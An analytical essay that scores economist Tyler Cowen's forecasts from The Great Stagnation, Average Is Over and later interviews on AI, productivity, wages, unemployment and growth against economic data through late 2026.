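# Tyler Cowen's predictions on AI, growth and labor, scored against events

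## The Great Stagnation and Average Is Over: the forecasts of 2011 and 2013

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has made forecasts on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, on his podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, and in his former Bloomberg column. Some are single sentences in posts about other topics. The earliest forecasts relevant to machine intelligence come from two books. *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that American growth had been slow for decades and would eventually recover. *Average Is Over* (2013) described who would prosper once intelligent machines were used in ordinary jobs.

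### What it takes to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a claim, a date by which the claim should hold, and a measure that could show it to be wrong. For example, "productivity will recover" can't be scored without a date, such as 2031, and a measure, such as output per hour. Cowen usually gives the claim and either a date or a measure. If he names no measure, an obvious statistic can stand in, but if none exists, the forecast can't be checked.

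Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is *borne out* if what it described has happened, *partly borne out* if a substantial part has, and *contradicted* if events went the other way. It is *not yet due* if its date has not arrived. It *cannot be scored* if it lacks a date or measure that the claim needs, or if it is so hedged that any outcome would fit.

Much of the evidence consists of growth rates, whose units are easy to confuse. An increase in growth from 2% to 2.5% a year is a rise of half a percentage point, or 25 percent. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment, when the workforce becomes more skilled, or when firms get more out of the same people and equipment. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the last of these by measuring the output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain.

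Output per hour rose 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Extra capital per hour accounted for 0.9 percentage points and a more skilled workforce for 0.4, which left total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.8% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). TFP is calculated by subtracting the contributions of capital and labor, so it includes any error in measuring them, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) also points out.

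### The stagnation thesis and its deadline

Cowen argued in 2011 that the United States had long been eating "low-hanging fruit": free land, schooling for bright children who had never had any, and, above all, inventions that combined powerful machines with fossil fuels. He thought most of it was gone by about 1973. Once nearly every household owned a car, the next improvement was a better car, which changes a life much less than the first one did. As a result, growth in productivity and median incomes slowed.

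There is little doubt that growth has slowed. The Congressional Research Service calculates that output per person grew 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1999 and 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2024. Economists disagree about the cause. Some blame the long aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, or weaker competition between firms. Others think the statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, which would make part of the stagnation a measurement error.

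The book was more hopeful than its title. Cowen summarized its forecast in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020). The next big thing, the internet, had already arrived, he wrote, but institutions had not yet learned to use it. The stagnation would end when they put the internet at their center instead of treating it as an add-on. Speaking and writing around 2011, he expected this to happen within twenty years, though not within the next few, which sets a deadline of 2031.

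Cowen also predicted in the book that people would be deeply upset as the end drew near and would long for earlier times. This forecast cannot be scored, because he attached no measure to it and many Americans have nearly always been upset about politics.

### The reassessment of 2020 and 2021

In late 2020, Cowen began to think the stagnation might end soon. In his October Bloomberg column, which ran elsewhere as *It's getting better and worse at the same time*, he listed vaccines, cheap solar panels, batteries and reusable rockets, and concluded that "true breakthroughs may already be underway." In a November post on Marginal Revolution, *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), he wrote "We are not there yet" but thought the twenty-year forecast no longer looked so absurd.

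The December post came closest to a testable forecast. Cowen judged that the stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences and less obviously over elsewhere. He offered TFP as a quick metric. He thought it "entirely possible" that TFP growth in 2021 would be 5 or more, its highest ever, and expected "very high" figures to follow around the world for the next two years.

In April 2021 Cowen joined a panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The moderator, James Pethokoukis, published the exchange as *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation*. Cowen restated his twenty-year forecast and said "odds are what we're seeing today is the great stagnation ending." Reason's report on the panel, *Is the Great Stagnation Over?*, answered its headline with an unqualified "Yes," a stronger claim than Cowen had made. He had warned that the country might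 respond well to an emergency and then sink back into sloth.

He also thought that many of the new advances would add little to measured output per person, which makes the forecast harder to test. In his view, a malaria vaccine would be a huge gain for humanity but barely register in American GDP, and green energy mostly averts a catastrophe, which doesn't make anyone feel richer. When asked where an acceleration would show up, he answered "Public health statistics," though four months earlier he had proposed TFP as the metric.

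Cowen gave AI a central role only gradually. The December 2020 post listed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and DeepMind's work on protein folding among more than a dozen items. On the panel, Cowen credited "some mix of internet, computers, and computational power," and a month later, on *The end of our 50-year stagnation*, an episode of the TED Interview podcast, the emphasis was on science and medicine. In later interviews, he treated AI as the main cause of faster growth and estimated that it would add about half a percentage point a year.

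### What productivity did

The TFP column below comes from the index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service. The labor productivity column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* and, for the last row, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*. The bureau divides the years into slightly different periods, shown in brackets.

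| Period | TFP growth per year | Labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 to 1973 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 0.3% | 1.5% (1973 to 1997) |
| 1995 to 2004 | 1.5% | 3.3% (1997 to 2005) |
| 2005 to 2019 | 0.5% | 1.4% (2005 to 2018) |
| Since 2019 | 1.0% (to 2025) | 2.1% (to early 2026) |

Cowen's narrowest forecast was about TFP from 2021 to 2023. American TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, the most since 1959 but less than the 5% he had called "entirely possible". (Growth of 5% would not have been a record in this series, since TFP grew 6.2% in 1950.) Because he called 5% only possible, the shortfall does not contradict him. But he also forecast very high TFP for a few years, and the 1.1% fall in 2022 and 1.6% rise in 2023 contradict that, at least for the United States. His November claim that "true TFP" would be remarkably high in 2021 cannot be scored, because he meant a quantity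 that the official figures would miss.

The April 2021 judgment that the stagnation was probably ending did better. TFP has grown about twice as fast since 2019 as it did from 2005 to 2019. Labor productivity growth has returned to roughly its average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The most recent quarter looks stronger, with growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

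Two analyses from 2026 disagree on whether this is the end of stagnation or a temporary improvement. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on TFP. When they reran the model with data ending in 1997, during a boom, the signals were also mixed, and labor productivity again gave the higher probability. So a weak TFP reading does not rule out a boom that has already begun.

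In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies rejects the comparison with the 1990s. Output per hour can grow faster because output growth speeds up or because growth in hours slows. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. Recently, output growth has barely changed while growth in hours has slowed, which Luck attributes to firms letting go of workers they had held on to through 2020 and 2021. He also notes that the San Francisco Fed's version of TFP, which strips out the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew just 0.07% over the year to early 2026. If Luck is right, most of the pickup is a one-time adjustment. His evidence makes it hard to argue that a technology boom had arrived by 2025, but it is much weaker evidence against a later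 one.

Cowen's own dating gives a simpler reason for caution. TFP grew 1.5% a year for the nine years from 1995 to 2004, faster than it has grown since 2019, yet in 2011 Cowen still said the stagnation had run since about 1973. By that standard, the recent six years of 1.0% growth do not yet count as its end.

Incomes, the other half of the thesis, look worse. The bureau's yearly figures compound to a gain of about 8% in output per hour between 2020 and 2025, while average hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices ended slightly lower than it began. This comparison slightly understates pay growth, because firms shed many low-paid workers in 2020, which raised that year's average. But labor's share of output also fell, reaching 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*).

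The April 2021 judgment is therefore partly borne out. The twenty-year forecast itself is not yet due, and it has until 2031.

### The argument of Average Is Over

The second book took the recovery more or less for granted and asked who would get the money. Its argument has three premises.

- Intelligent machines complement some workers and replace others. A person who can work with a program, or manage and sell to people who do, becomes more valuable as the program improves. A person who does what the program does becomes less valuable.
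- Pay therefore splits. Cowen imagined 10 to 15 percent of Americans living extremely well. Much of the rest would see flat or falling wages, softened by cheap entertainment and cheap education.
- Measurement of workers becomes exact. Software records what each person contributes, and employers pay accordingly.

The third premise extended the forecast from wages to society. The Brookings review *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* highlighted the book's term for the result, a "hyper-meritocracy" in which employers judge people with "a sometimes oppressive precision." Self-motivation would count for more and family background for less. A good degree would no longer be enough to bring an unmotivated graduate into the upper middle class.

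Brookings found the two-class future plausible, since about 60 percent of the jobs lost in the recession had paid middling wages and 73 percent of those added since had paid low ones. It objected to the idea of a meritocracy because people get jobs through those they know, and winners and losers would live in different neighborhoods and share few institutions. Precise measurement helps only people who get close enough to an employer to be measured. This is a serious gap in the argument, and it also makes the premise impossible to score, because a test would have to show whether motivated children of poor parents now rise more easily because of measurement, and the book proposed no statistic or date for that.

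### Freestyle chess as the model for work

Cowen, a strong chess player in his youth, drew his main picture of future work from freestyle chess, in which players may use any help, including several programs at once. The person runs the engines, compares their suggestions when they differ, decides which positions to give more computing time, and chooses the move.

The original example is a tournament held on the website Playchess in 2005. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary machines because they were very good at directing the machines' analysis. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. The result is appealing, but it is weak evidence because a few games can decide a single knockout event.

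Cowen drew lessons for offices and hospitals from freestyle chess. He argued that the best team combines a person and a machine, and that the person doesn't need to be an expert in the task but has to know when to defer to the machine. He also argued that below some level of skill, adding a person produces worse results than the machine would get alone.

In chess, that level has since risen above every human player. Engines in 2005 had blind spots, such as blocked positions and very long plans, that an alert human could notice. People can find few blind spots in today's engines during a game, and overruling the engine usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, nearly every top-level game is a draw, however much care the humans take over openings and computing time. Cowen anticipated this within months of the book's publication, when he asked on his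 blog what humans were still good for in freestyle chess and suggested that the turning point might be near.

The claim that the best chess player is a team of human and machine is contradicted. Cowen's wider claim, that pay would go to people who work well with machines, could still be true, because most jobs are less closed than a chess game. Somebody has to choose the goals, and there are customers who want to deal with a person. But Cowen did not say how long the partnership would last and gave no measure of what it would pay, so the wider claim cannot be scored. Chess, the field he chose as his model, suggests the partnership may not last, since the human's contribution there went from decisive to roughly nothing in under two decades.

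### Cowen's own list

In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Cowen posted fifteen forecasts from the book on Marginal Revolution under the title *Predictions from Average is Over*. He assessed them in one sentence, writing that not all had come true, "but many have or others are on the verge of realization." He did not say which forecasts belonged in each group.

Some of the fifteen hold up well. The first was that growing power and generality in AI would prove a major breakthrough "within a foreseeable time period." This has been borne out, and though the date was vague, the forecast was bolder in 2013 than it looks now. Cowen was also right that cheating with AI would become a major issue, beginning with chess. In September 2022 an accusation against the young grandmaster Hans Niemann made international news, and Kenneth Regan, the statistician of chess cheating whom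 Cowen had singled out, was among those who examined the games. Schools were struggling with chatbot essays within the year. Other items, such as the rising importance of marketing, have no date and would be hard to get wrong. Two more, on machines doing science and economic research, concern AI's capabilities rather than people's earnings.

The list omits the central forecast of *Average Is Over*, a split between the 10 to 15 percent who would prosper and everyone else, whose wages would be flat. It also omits freestyle chess. The nearest item is that returns in the labor market would go to people "capable and willing to work with such services," which is much milder than the split the book described. Cowen called these "some of the key predictions," so he did not claim the list was complete.

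### Wages since 2013

The evidence on pay runs against that central forecast. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that after the pandemic, wages in the United States grew fastest for the lowest-paid workers. This reversed about a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th). It also reduced the college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over people without a degree. The premium had risen steeply in the 1980s and 1990s but had already been roughly flat for about a decade.

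They explain the finding mainly by a labor shortage rather than by technology. Low-paid workers, especially young ones without degrees, found it easier to quit for better jobs, so firms that had been able to pay poorly had to compete for staff. The finding may therefore count less against Cowen, since a tight labor market can temporarily hide a technological trend without reversing it. By 2025 the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker again showed raises for the lowest-paid quarter of workers falling behind those of the best-paid.

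Labor's record-low share of output, which a defender of the book could also cite, measures how income is divided between workers as a group and the owners of capital. The book's main divide was instead between workers who complement machines and workers who do not.

Cowen named no year by which the 10 to 15 percent would have pulled away, so only the direction of his forecast can be scored. In the first decade after publication, AI improved faster than almost anyone had expected, but the gap between high and low wages narrowed and the wage premium for a degree stopped growing. These wage trends contradict his forecast of polarization.

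### Online education and teachers as coaches

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen expected effective online education to become available soon at little or no cost, but left open how many people would want it. The forecast about supply was borne out, though it was not much of a risk, since Khan Academy was already offering free lessons and Coursera and edX had opened in 2012, the year before the book came out. Low prices did not create the demand. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, found that only about 3% of participants in the courses Harvard and MIT ran on edX finished in 2017–18. Cowen's caution about demand was wiser than the enthusiasm of the time, but it gets no verdict because he forecast no level of interest.

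He also expected good teaching to become more like coaching and mentorship as AI took over providing information. Chatbots can now explain most school and undergraduate material on request, so the premise holds, but it is much less clear whether teachers have changed what they do. Many have focused on keeping chatbots out of homework, which is closer to policing than to mentorship. This forecast cannot be scored, because Cowen set no date and no standard statistic tracks how teachers divide their time between explaining and coaching.

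## Jobs: most work changed, no mass unemployment

*Average Is Over* was about how pay would divide among people with jobs. Since ChatGPT appeared, interviewers have mostly asked Cowen whether there will be enough jobs at all. He had given his answer before it came out, in the column *Artificial Intelligence Could Be a Great Equalizer* (2022), where he wrote that more AI "does not necessarily mean fewer jobs." He has made many more specific forecasts since, and they fall under four claims that people often run together:

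- Mass unemployment: a large share of the people who want work can't find it, for years.
- Occupational loss: particular occupations shrink, but the people in them find other work.
- Changed work: people keep their jobs but spend their days on different tasks.
- Lost pay or status: members of a profession still have work, but earn less or matter less.

Cowen expects AI to change most work without causing mass unemployment. He has never said what level of unemployment would prove him wrong, but the economist Guy Berger gives a usable threshold in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger 2026). He defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013 or worse, lasting longer. US unemployment in those years was mostly between 7% and 10%.

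### The forecasts

In his boldest statement about unemployment, Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2024 that he expected "full employment pretty much forever." He was less sure that people would like the remaining work, and feared that "a kind of demoralization" might set in, though he said he had no good prediction about it.

On January 30, 2026, the hosts of TBPN, a live technology show, asked Cowen about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had warned of 10% to 20% unemployment. Cowen disagreed, saying that unemployment gets that high when a government closes all the stores or inflation falls suddenly. He expected only "somewhat higher" unemployment for a while as workers moved between sectors. By May he had dropped the qualification. "AI will not bring mass unemployment," he told a conference in New York, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest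 problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Cowen gave his clearest deadline for particular industries in an April 2025 interview, when he said that many companies with "mid tier quality software" would be devastated within five years, though not as quickly as "some of the crazy people think." When the host suggested that accounting firms serving small businesses were in similar trouble, Cowen called it a great example. This forecast is about companies and their share prices. It implies job losses only indirectly, because programmers at a failed software company can find work elsewhere.

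In a 2024 column, Cowen also expected good graphic design to become very cheap or even free. In a 2026 interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, he said call centers would be "much more fully automated in less than ten years" (Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*).

In the May keynote, Cowen said AI would "change most jobs" and that virtually everyone would end up in a job very different from the one they had expected. More narrowly, he said the tasks students now hand to AI are ones they won't be doing in two or three years anyway. He told Hellermark that the change would be slow inside existing firms, because managers hate telling a 40-year-old to relearn everything, much as they hate cutting wages.

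Cowen predicted that AI could limit the earnings and status of "wordcels," slang for people who make a living from their skill with words, in a Bloomberg column quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Practicing my handwriting in 1439*. He expected writing well and speaking several languages to be worth less in five years. In the 2026 keynote, he said that Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners "might lose," while people with initiative would gain, including immigrants and workers in poor countries.

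He told Hellermark that people earning $2 million a year in Manhattan would end up making $350,000 at an energy company in Houston. A few months earlier, on TBPN, he had described a drop from $1.4 million to $300,000, so these numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

### Why he expects enough work

Cowen expects no mass unemployment mainly because he thinks AI will create tasks as well as remove them. He expects it to produce more ideas in biology than anyone can test by simulation, so laboratories will need "literally millions of humans", most of them without doctorates, to run experiments. He also thinks better batteries will make solar power more attractive, and people will have to install the panels. He expects energy companies to hire heavily and governments to need more lawyers to write laws for AI.

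Cowen thinks many of the new jobs will be in new companies. In TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026), he predicted a large number of firms with high revenue and very few employees, started by self-taught young people he calls "AI maniacs." This is an odd argument for full employment, because firms that small add up to many jobs only if there are a great many of them. He has not said how many he expects.

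A better argument is that people like to be persuaded, taught and cared for by other people, and that somebody has to accept legal liability. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, also expects the relational side of work to become scarce and therefore valuable. Cowen told Lichtenberg that Imas was "right about many things."

Hellermark asked why a company would keep the rest of its staff if it needs only so many people to deal with customers. Cowen answered that regulation would protect some jobs, but that the main reason was comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or plan 10 home visits in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or plan one visit. For each visit planned, the AI gives up 10 contracts it could have drafted, while the person gives up only one. Total output is therefore higher if the person plans the visits, even though the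 AI is better at both tasks.

Comparative advantage can earn people a living only while AI capacity is scarce. If a firm can run another AI system for less than a person needs to live on, it will do that rather than pay the person a living wage.

The strongest objection to Cowen's view is that AI could also learn the new tasks that displaced workers move to. When machines took over farming and weaving, people moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Patel made a version of this objection when he said that AI could give every barbershop 1,000 times the workers. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) reports that Tao Lin, who works on Anthropic's safeguards team, expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. Lin thinks AI could match the best experts in almost every field by around the end of 2027, and that robots could later do manual jobs.

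Cowen replied to Patel that once intelligence is plentiful, production runs into other limits, such as energy, regulation and human resistance. These limits may explain why output won't grow explosively, but they don't show that people will have jobs, because a shortage of power or permits can hold back an economy without employing many people.

He answered Hellermark more directly. He said that most things still "go through human bodies" because there are no universal humanoid robots, and that although AI will run some sectors alone, it won't run most of the economy for "the next 20 or 30 years." That is a decent reason to expect plenty of work for a few decades, but it no longer applies once capable robots arrive, and Cowen offers few other arguments about that period.

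### Unemployment is low, but so is hiring

Unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.6% in November 2025, according to Haver Analytics. It then fell to 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). None of these figures is close to Berger's threshold.

Hiring looks much worse. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said employment had changed little on net since April (Calculated Risk, *November Employment Report*, 2025). Growth in 2026 has averaged a modest 71,000 jobs a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. These monthly numbers are shaky, and the bureau has just lowered its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000 (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

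Economists disagree about whether employers want fewer workers or have fewer to hire. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong," arguing that most people who want a job already have one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed instead to employers struggling with high interest rates and inflation.

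If employers want fewer workers, AI could be one reason, but Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the US labor market in July (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

A shortage of workers fits 2026 better than 2025. Unemployment was still rising in late 2025, which suggests weak demand for labor. Over the year to November 2026, unemployment fell while the labor force shrank by a million. But hourly pay rose only 3% over that year while prices rose 3.7%, which is strange if firms are competing for scarce staff. The unemployment rate also falls when unemployed people stop looking for work, because it no longer counts them. The national figures are good evidence against mass unemployment, but they don't show how many people firms would have hired without AI.

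### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already leaving some people without jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compare employment in the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

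Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the less exposed ones grew about 10%. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% with data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

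The 19% is a gap between occupations, not the share of jobs lost. If a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the gap widens because there is one fewer programmer and one more electrician, even though the graduate is employed. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell only about 2%, while total employment rose about 6%.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also warn that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses, where Cowen expects much of the hiring. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It seems more likely than not that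 AI explains some of the gap.

Erik Brynjolfsson himself thinks AI will probably affect entry-level jobs but sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction," according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which quotes a Washington Post interview. This is close to Cowen's position. When TBPN asked him in January whether students would suffer most from a rise in unemployment, he replied, "That's already happening."

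### Call centers

Call centers ought to be among the first places where AI replaces people, since much of the work is conversation on a limited range of topics. Hellermark asked Cowen why call centers did not already have more automation and unemployment. Cowen answered that "we haven't figured out how to use the very best models" (Sana).

Neither of them gave employment figures, so the exchange can't show how far automation has gone. Even a count of jobs could understate the change if AI is handling calls that firms would otherwise have hired people to take. Cowen thinks call centers matter little to the wider economy "outside of, say, Hyderabad."

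### Verdicts on the four claims

Cowen's forecast that AI would not cause mass unemployment has held through November 2026, but it remains open because he said "forever." It also hasn't faced a hard test, since by his own account hardly anyone in most companies knows how to work with the new software. His January forecast of somewhat higher unemployment during the transition cannot be scored because he gave no date or size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported 4.4% unemployment for December 2025, and the rate has fallen since then.

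The forecasts of occupational loss are not yet due. The five-year forecast about mid-tier software companies runs to April 2030, and the one about call centers runs to 2036. The graphic design forecast has no date, so it cannot be scored.

Cowen's general claim about changed work cannot be scored because he set no date and did not say how different a job must be to count as changed. About half of American workers use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but someone who gets a chatbot to draft a memo may otherwise have the same job as before. Berger also expects more disruption within roles than across them, but that agreement is not evidence that Cowen is right. His narrower forecast about students' tasks is not due until 2028 or 2029.

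The forecast that lawyers, consultants and finance partners would lose pay and status cannot be scored, again because it has no date. The forecast about writing skill has a five-year limit that has not yet passed. So far the ADP data point to different losers, with beginners missing out on jobs while employment of experienced workers holds steady. Cowen did expect law firms to hire fewer junior lawyers, but he expected partners to be the main losers. The study's pay figures reveal little about partners because they cover only base pay, which leaves out bonuses and equity, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

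## Growth: half a percentage point a year and no explosion

Cowen was confident about jobs partly because he thought AI would take decades to spread through most of the economy. His best-known forecast, that AI will raise US economic growth by about half a percentage point a year, is based on the same view.

### The number since 2023

In an August 2023 column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth, and he stressed the word "guess." By his October 2024 interview with Patel, released on January 9, 2025, he had settled on "something like half a percentage point a year." Cowen (2025) called the figure "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, posted on February 3. In May 2026 he was still forecasting a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%, according to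 Lichtenberg.

In January 2026 Cowen thought a full percentage point was possible, though not his base case, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Tyler Cowen* (2026). When Hellermark asked in the Sana interview what would raise his estimate to two points or more, Cowen said he would update "immediately" if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to integrate AI, but he thought this "highly, highly unlikely." Better models alone would not change his estimate, because he thinks the bottleneck is how people use AI. This helps explain why the estimate has stayed the same since 2024 even though AI has improved enormously.

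Over 50 years, growing at 2.5% a year instead of 2% would leave income per head 28% higher. The $80,000 a head that Cowen started from in the 2023 column would become about $215,000 at 2% (80,000 × 1.02^50) and about $275,000 at 2.5%. He also thinks faster growth could rescue the public finances, but he has wavered on how much is needed. In May 2026 he said that at 2.5% growth the federal debt "converges to a manageable level." In January, according to TBPN Digest, he expected years of roughly 7% inflation to shrink the debt, and thought avoiding that would take a full point of extra growth.

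### A slow half of the economy

Patel asked why AI would not bring explosive growth of 20% a year or more, which would double the economy in less than four years. Cowen first pointed to government, health care, education and nonprofits. He roughly guessed that they make up half of the US economy and that replacing the institutions that fail to use AI well would take about 30 years.

If half the economy grows at 2%, the other half must grow at 38% for total growth to reach 20% (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 38 = 20), but at only 3% for the total to reach 2.5%. A slow half therefore makes explosive growth very hard to achieve, but it doesn't limit the total to 2.5%. If the fast half grew at 8%, the total would be 5%.

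Rapid total growth gets harder to sustain over time because of cost disease, the tendency of slow sectors to take a rising share of spending. Prices fall in the sectors that become more productive, while slow sectors have to raise wages to keep workers who could leave. If the fast sectors fell from half of spending to 40% and still grew at 38%, total growth would drop to 16.4%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones found that cost disease can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

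Patel used barbershops to challenge this mechanism. If AI can supply workers everywhere, he argued, slow sectors no longer have to compete for scarce labor. Cowen replied that production would run into other limits. He was treating cost disease as one case of a more general problem, in which extra intelligence is worth less because other inputs hold back output. His answer is reasonable, but he gives up the original mechanism, and his argument now depends on how hard it is to expand the other inputs.

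### Bottlenecks and weak links

Cowen repeatedly uses medicine as an example. If AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Other obstacles he mentions are energy, employees who hate AI, and parents who raised their children for a different world. Some problems, such as the lack of reliable clean water in much of sub-Saharan Africa, persist even though people are intelligent enough to solve them.

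Patel replied that AI would supply billions of extra workers, as conscientious as they are smart, who would write the best reports the FDA had ever seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the mistaken belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. Mowshowitz accepted that energy could be a limit, but thought the economy would grow a great deal before reaching it. He also thought the half-point estimate made sense only if AI stopped well short of superintelligence. In the February 2025 post, Cowen doesn't mention Mowshowitz, but he denies that any of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models can do.

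They disagree most sharply about population. When Patel asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled, Cowen was not sure that growth would noticeably change. He pointed out that Renaissance Florence produced its art with about 60,000 people. In 2023 he had argued that all the talent that joined the world economy from Korea, China and India had not visibly raised US growth. Yet he agreed that a world with a tenth of the people could not support today's economy. He called this "oddly asymmetric", and his only explanation was that organizations tend to collapse when they shrink too much. The evidence from Asia is fairly weak, because US growth might have been lower without that talent.

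Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that they do not decisively rule it out. Cowen could accept that conclusion and still consider explosive growth very unlikely.

In the O-ring model, the extreme case of a bottleneck, the weakest part of a process sets the output of the whole. The economist Michael Kremer named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen compares it to a basketball team whose opponents keep taking open shots against its worst defender. He argues that humans will soon be the worst performers, so a smarter AI model's extra intelligence will mostly be wasted wherever it has to work with people.

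One way out is to remove the people, as Cowen expects in call centers, but doing so in a few places isn't enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. In one of his illustrative calculations, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

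The 19% is a useful check on Cowen's forecast of half a percentage point a year because it shows the speed his forecast implies. A 19% gain adds half a point a year if spread over 35 years and about 1.8 points a year if spread over ten.

Models like this could be wrong about AI in particular. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that a related model by Jones and Tonetti relies on data from roughly the past 40 years and treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. The model therefore can't represent AI that speeds up its own improvement.

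### Slow diffusion and smooth growth

New technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years, and Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity but much more slowly than AI researchers think. Hellermark objected that half of all knowledge workers were using AI within two or three years. But many people can use a tool without using it much. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but that only 5.7% of working hours involved it in the middle of that year. Early factories likewise gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the big improvement came decades later, when owners redesigned the floor plans.

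Cowen also points to how steady past growth has been. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. British growth was about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, and averaged 2.4% in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. Cowen admits he can't explain this steadiness, but he thinks anyone else who can't should be wary of forecasts far from 2%.

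In Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu considers large accelerations something of a historical norm, because growth is much faster today than before the Industrial Revolution and farming societies probably grew faster than hunter-gatherers. This history is a good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 2%, but it is less useful for predicting the next decade because the earlier accelerations took centuries or longer.

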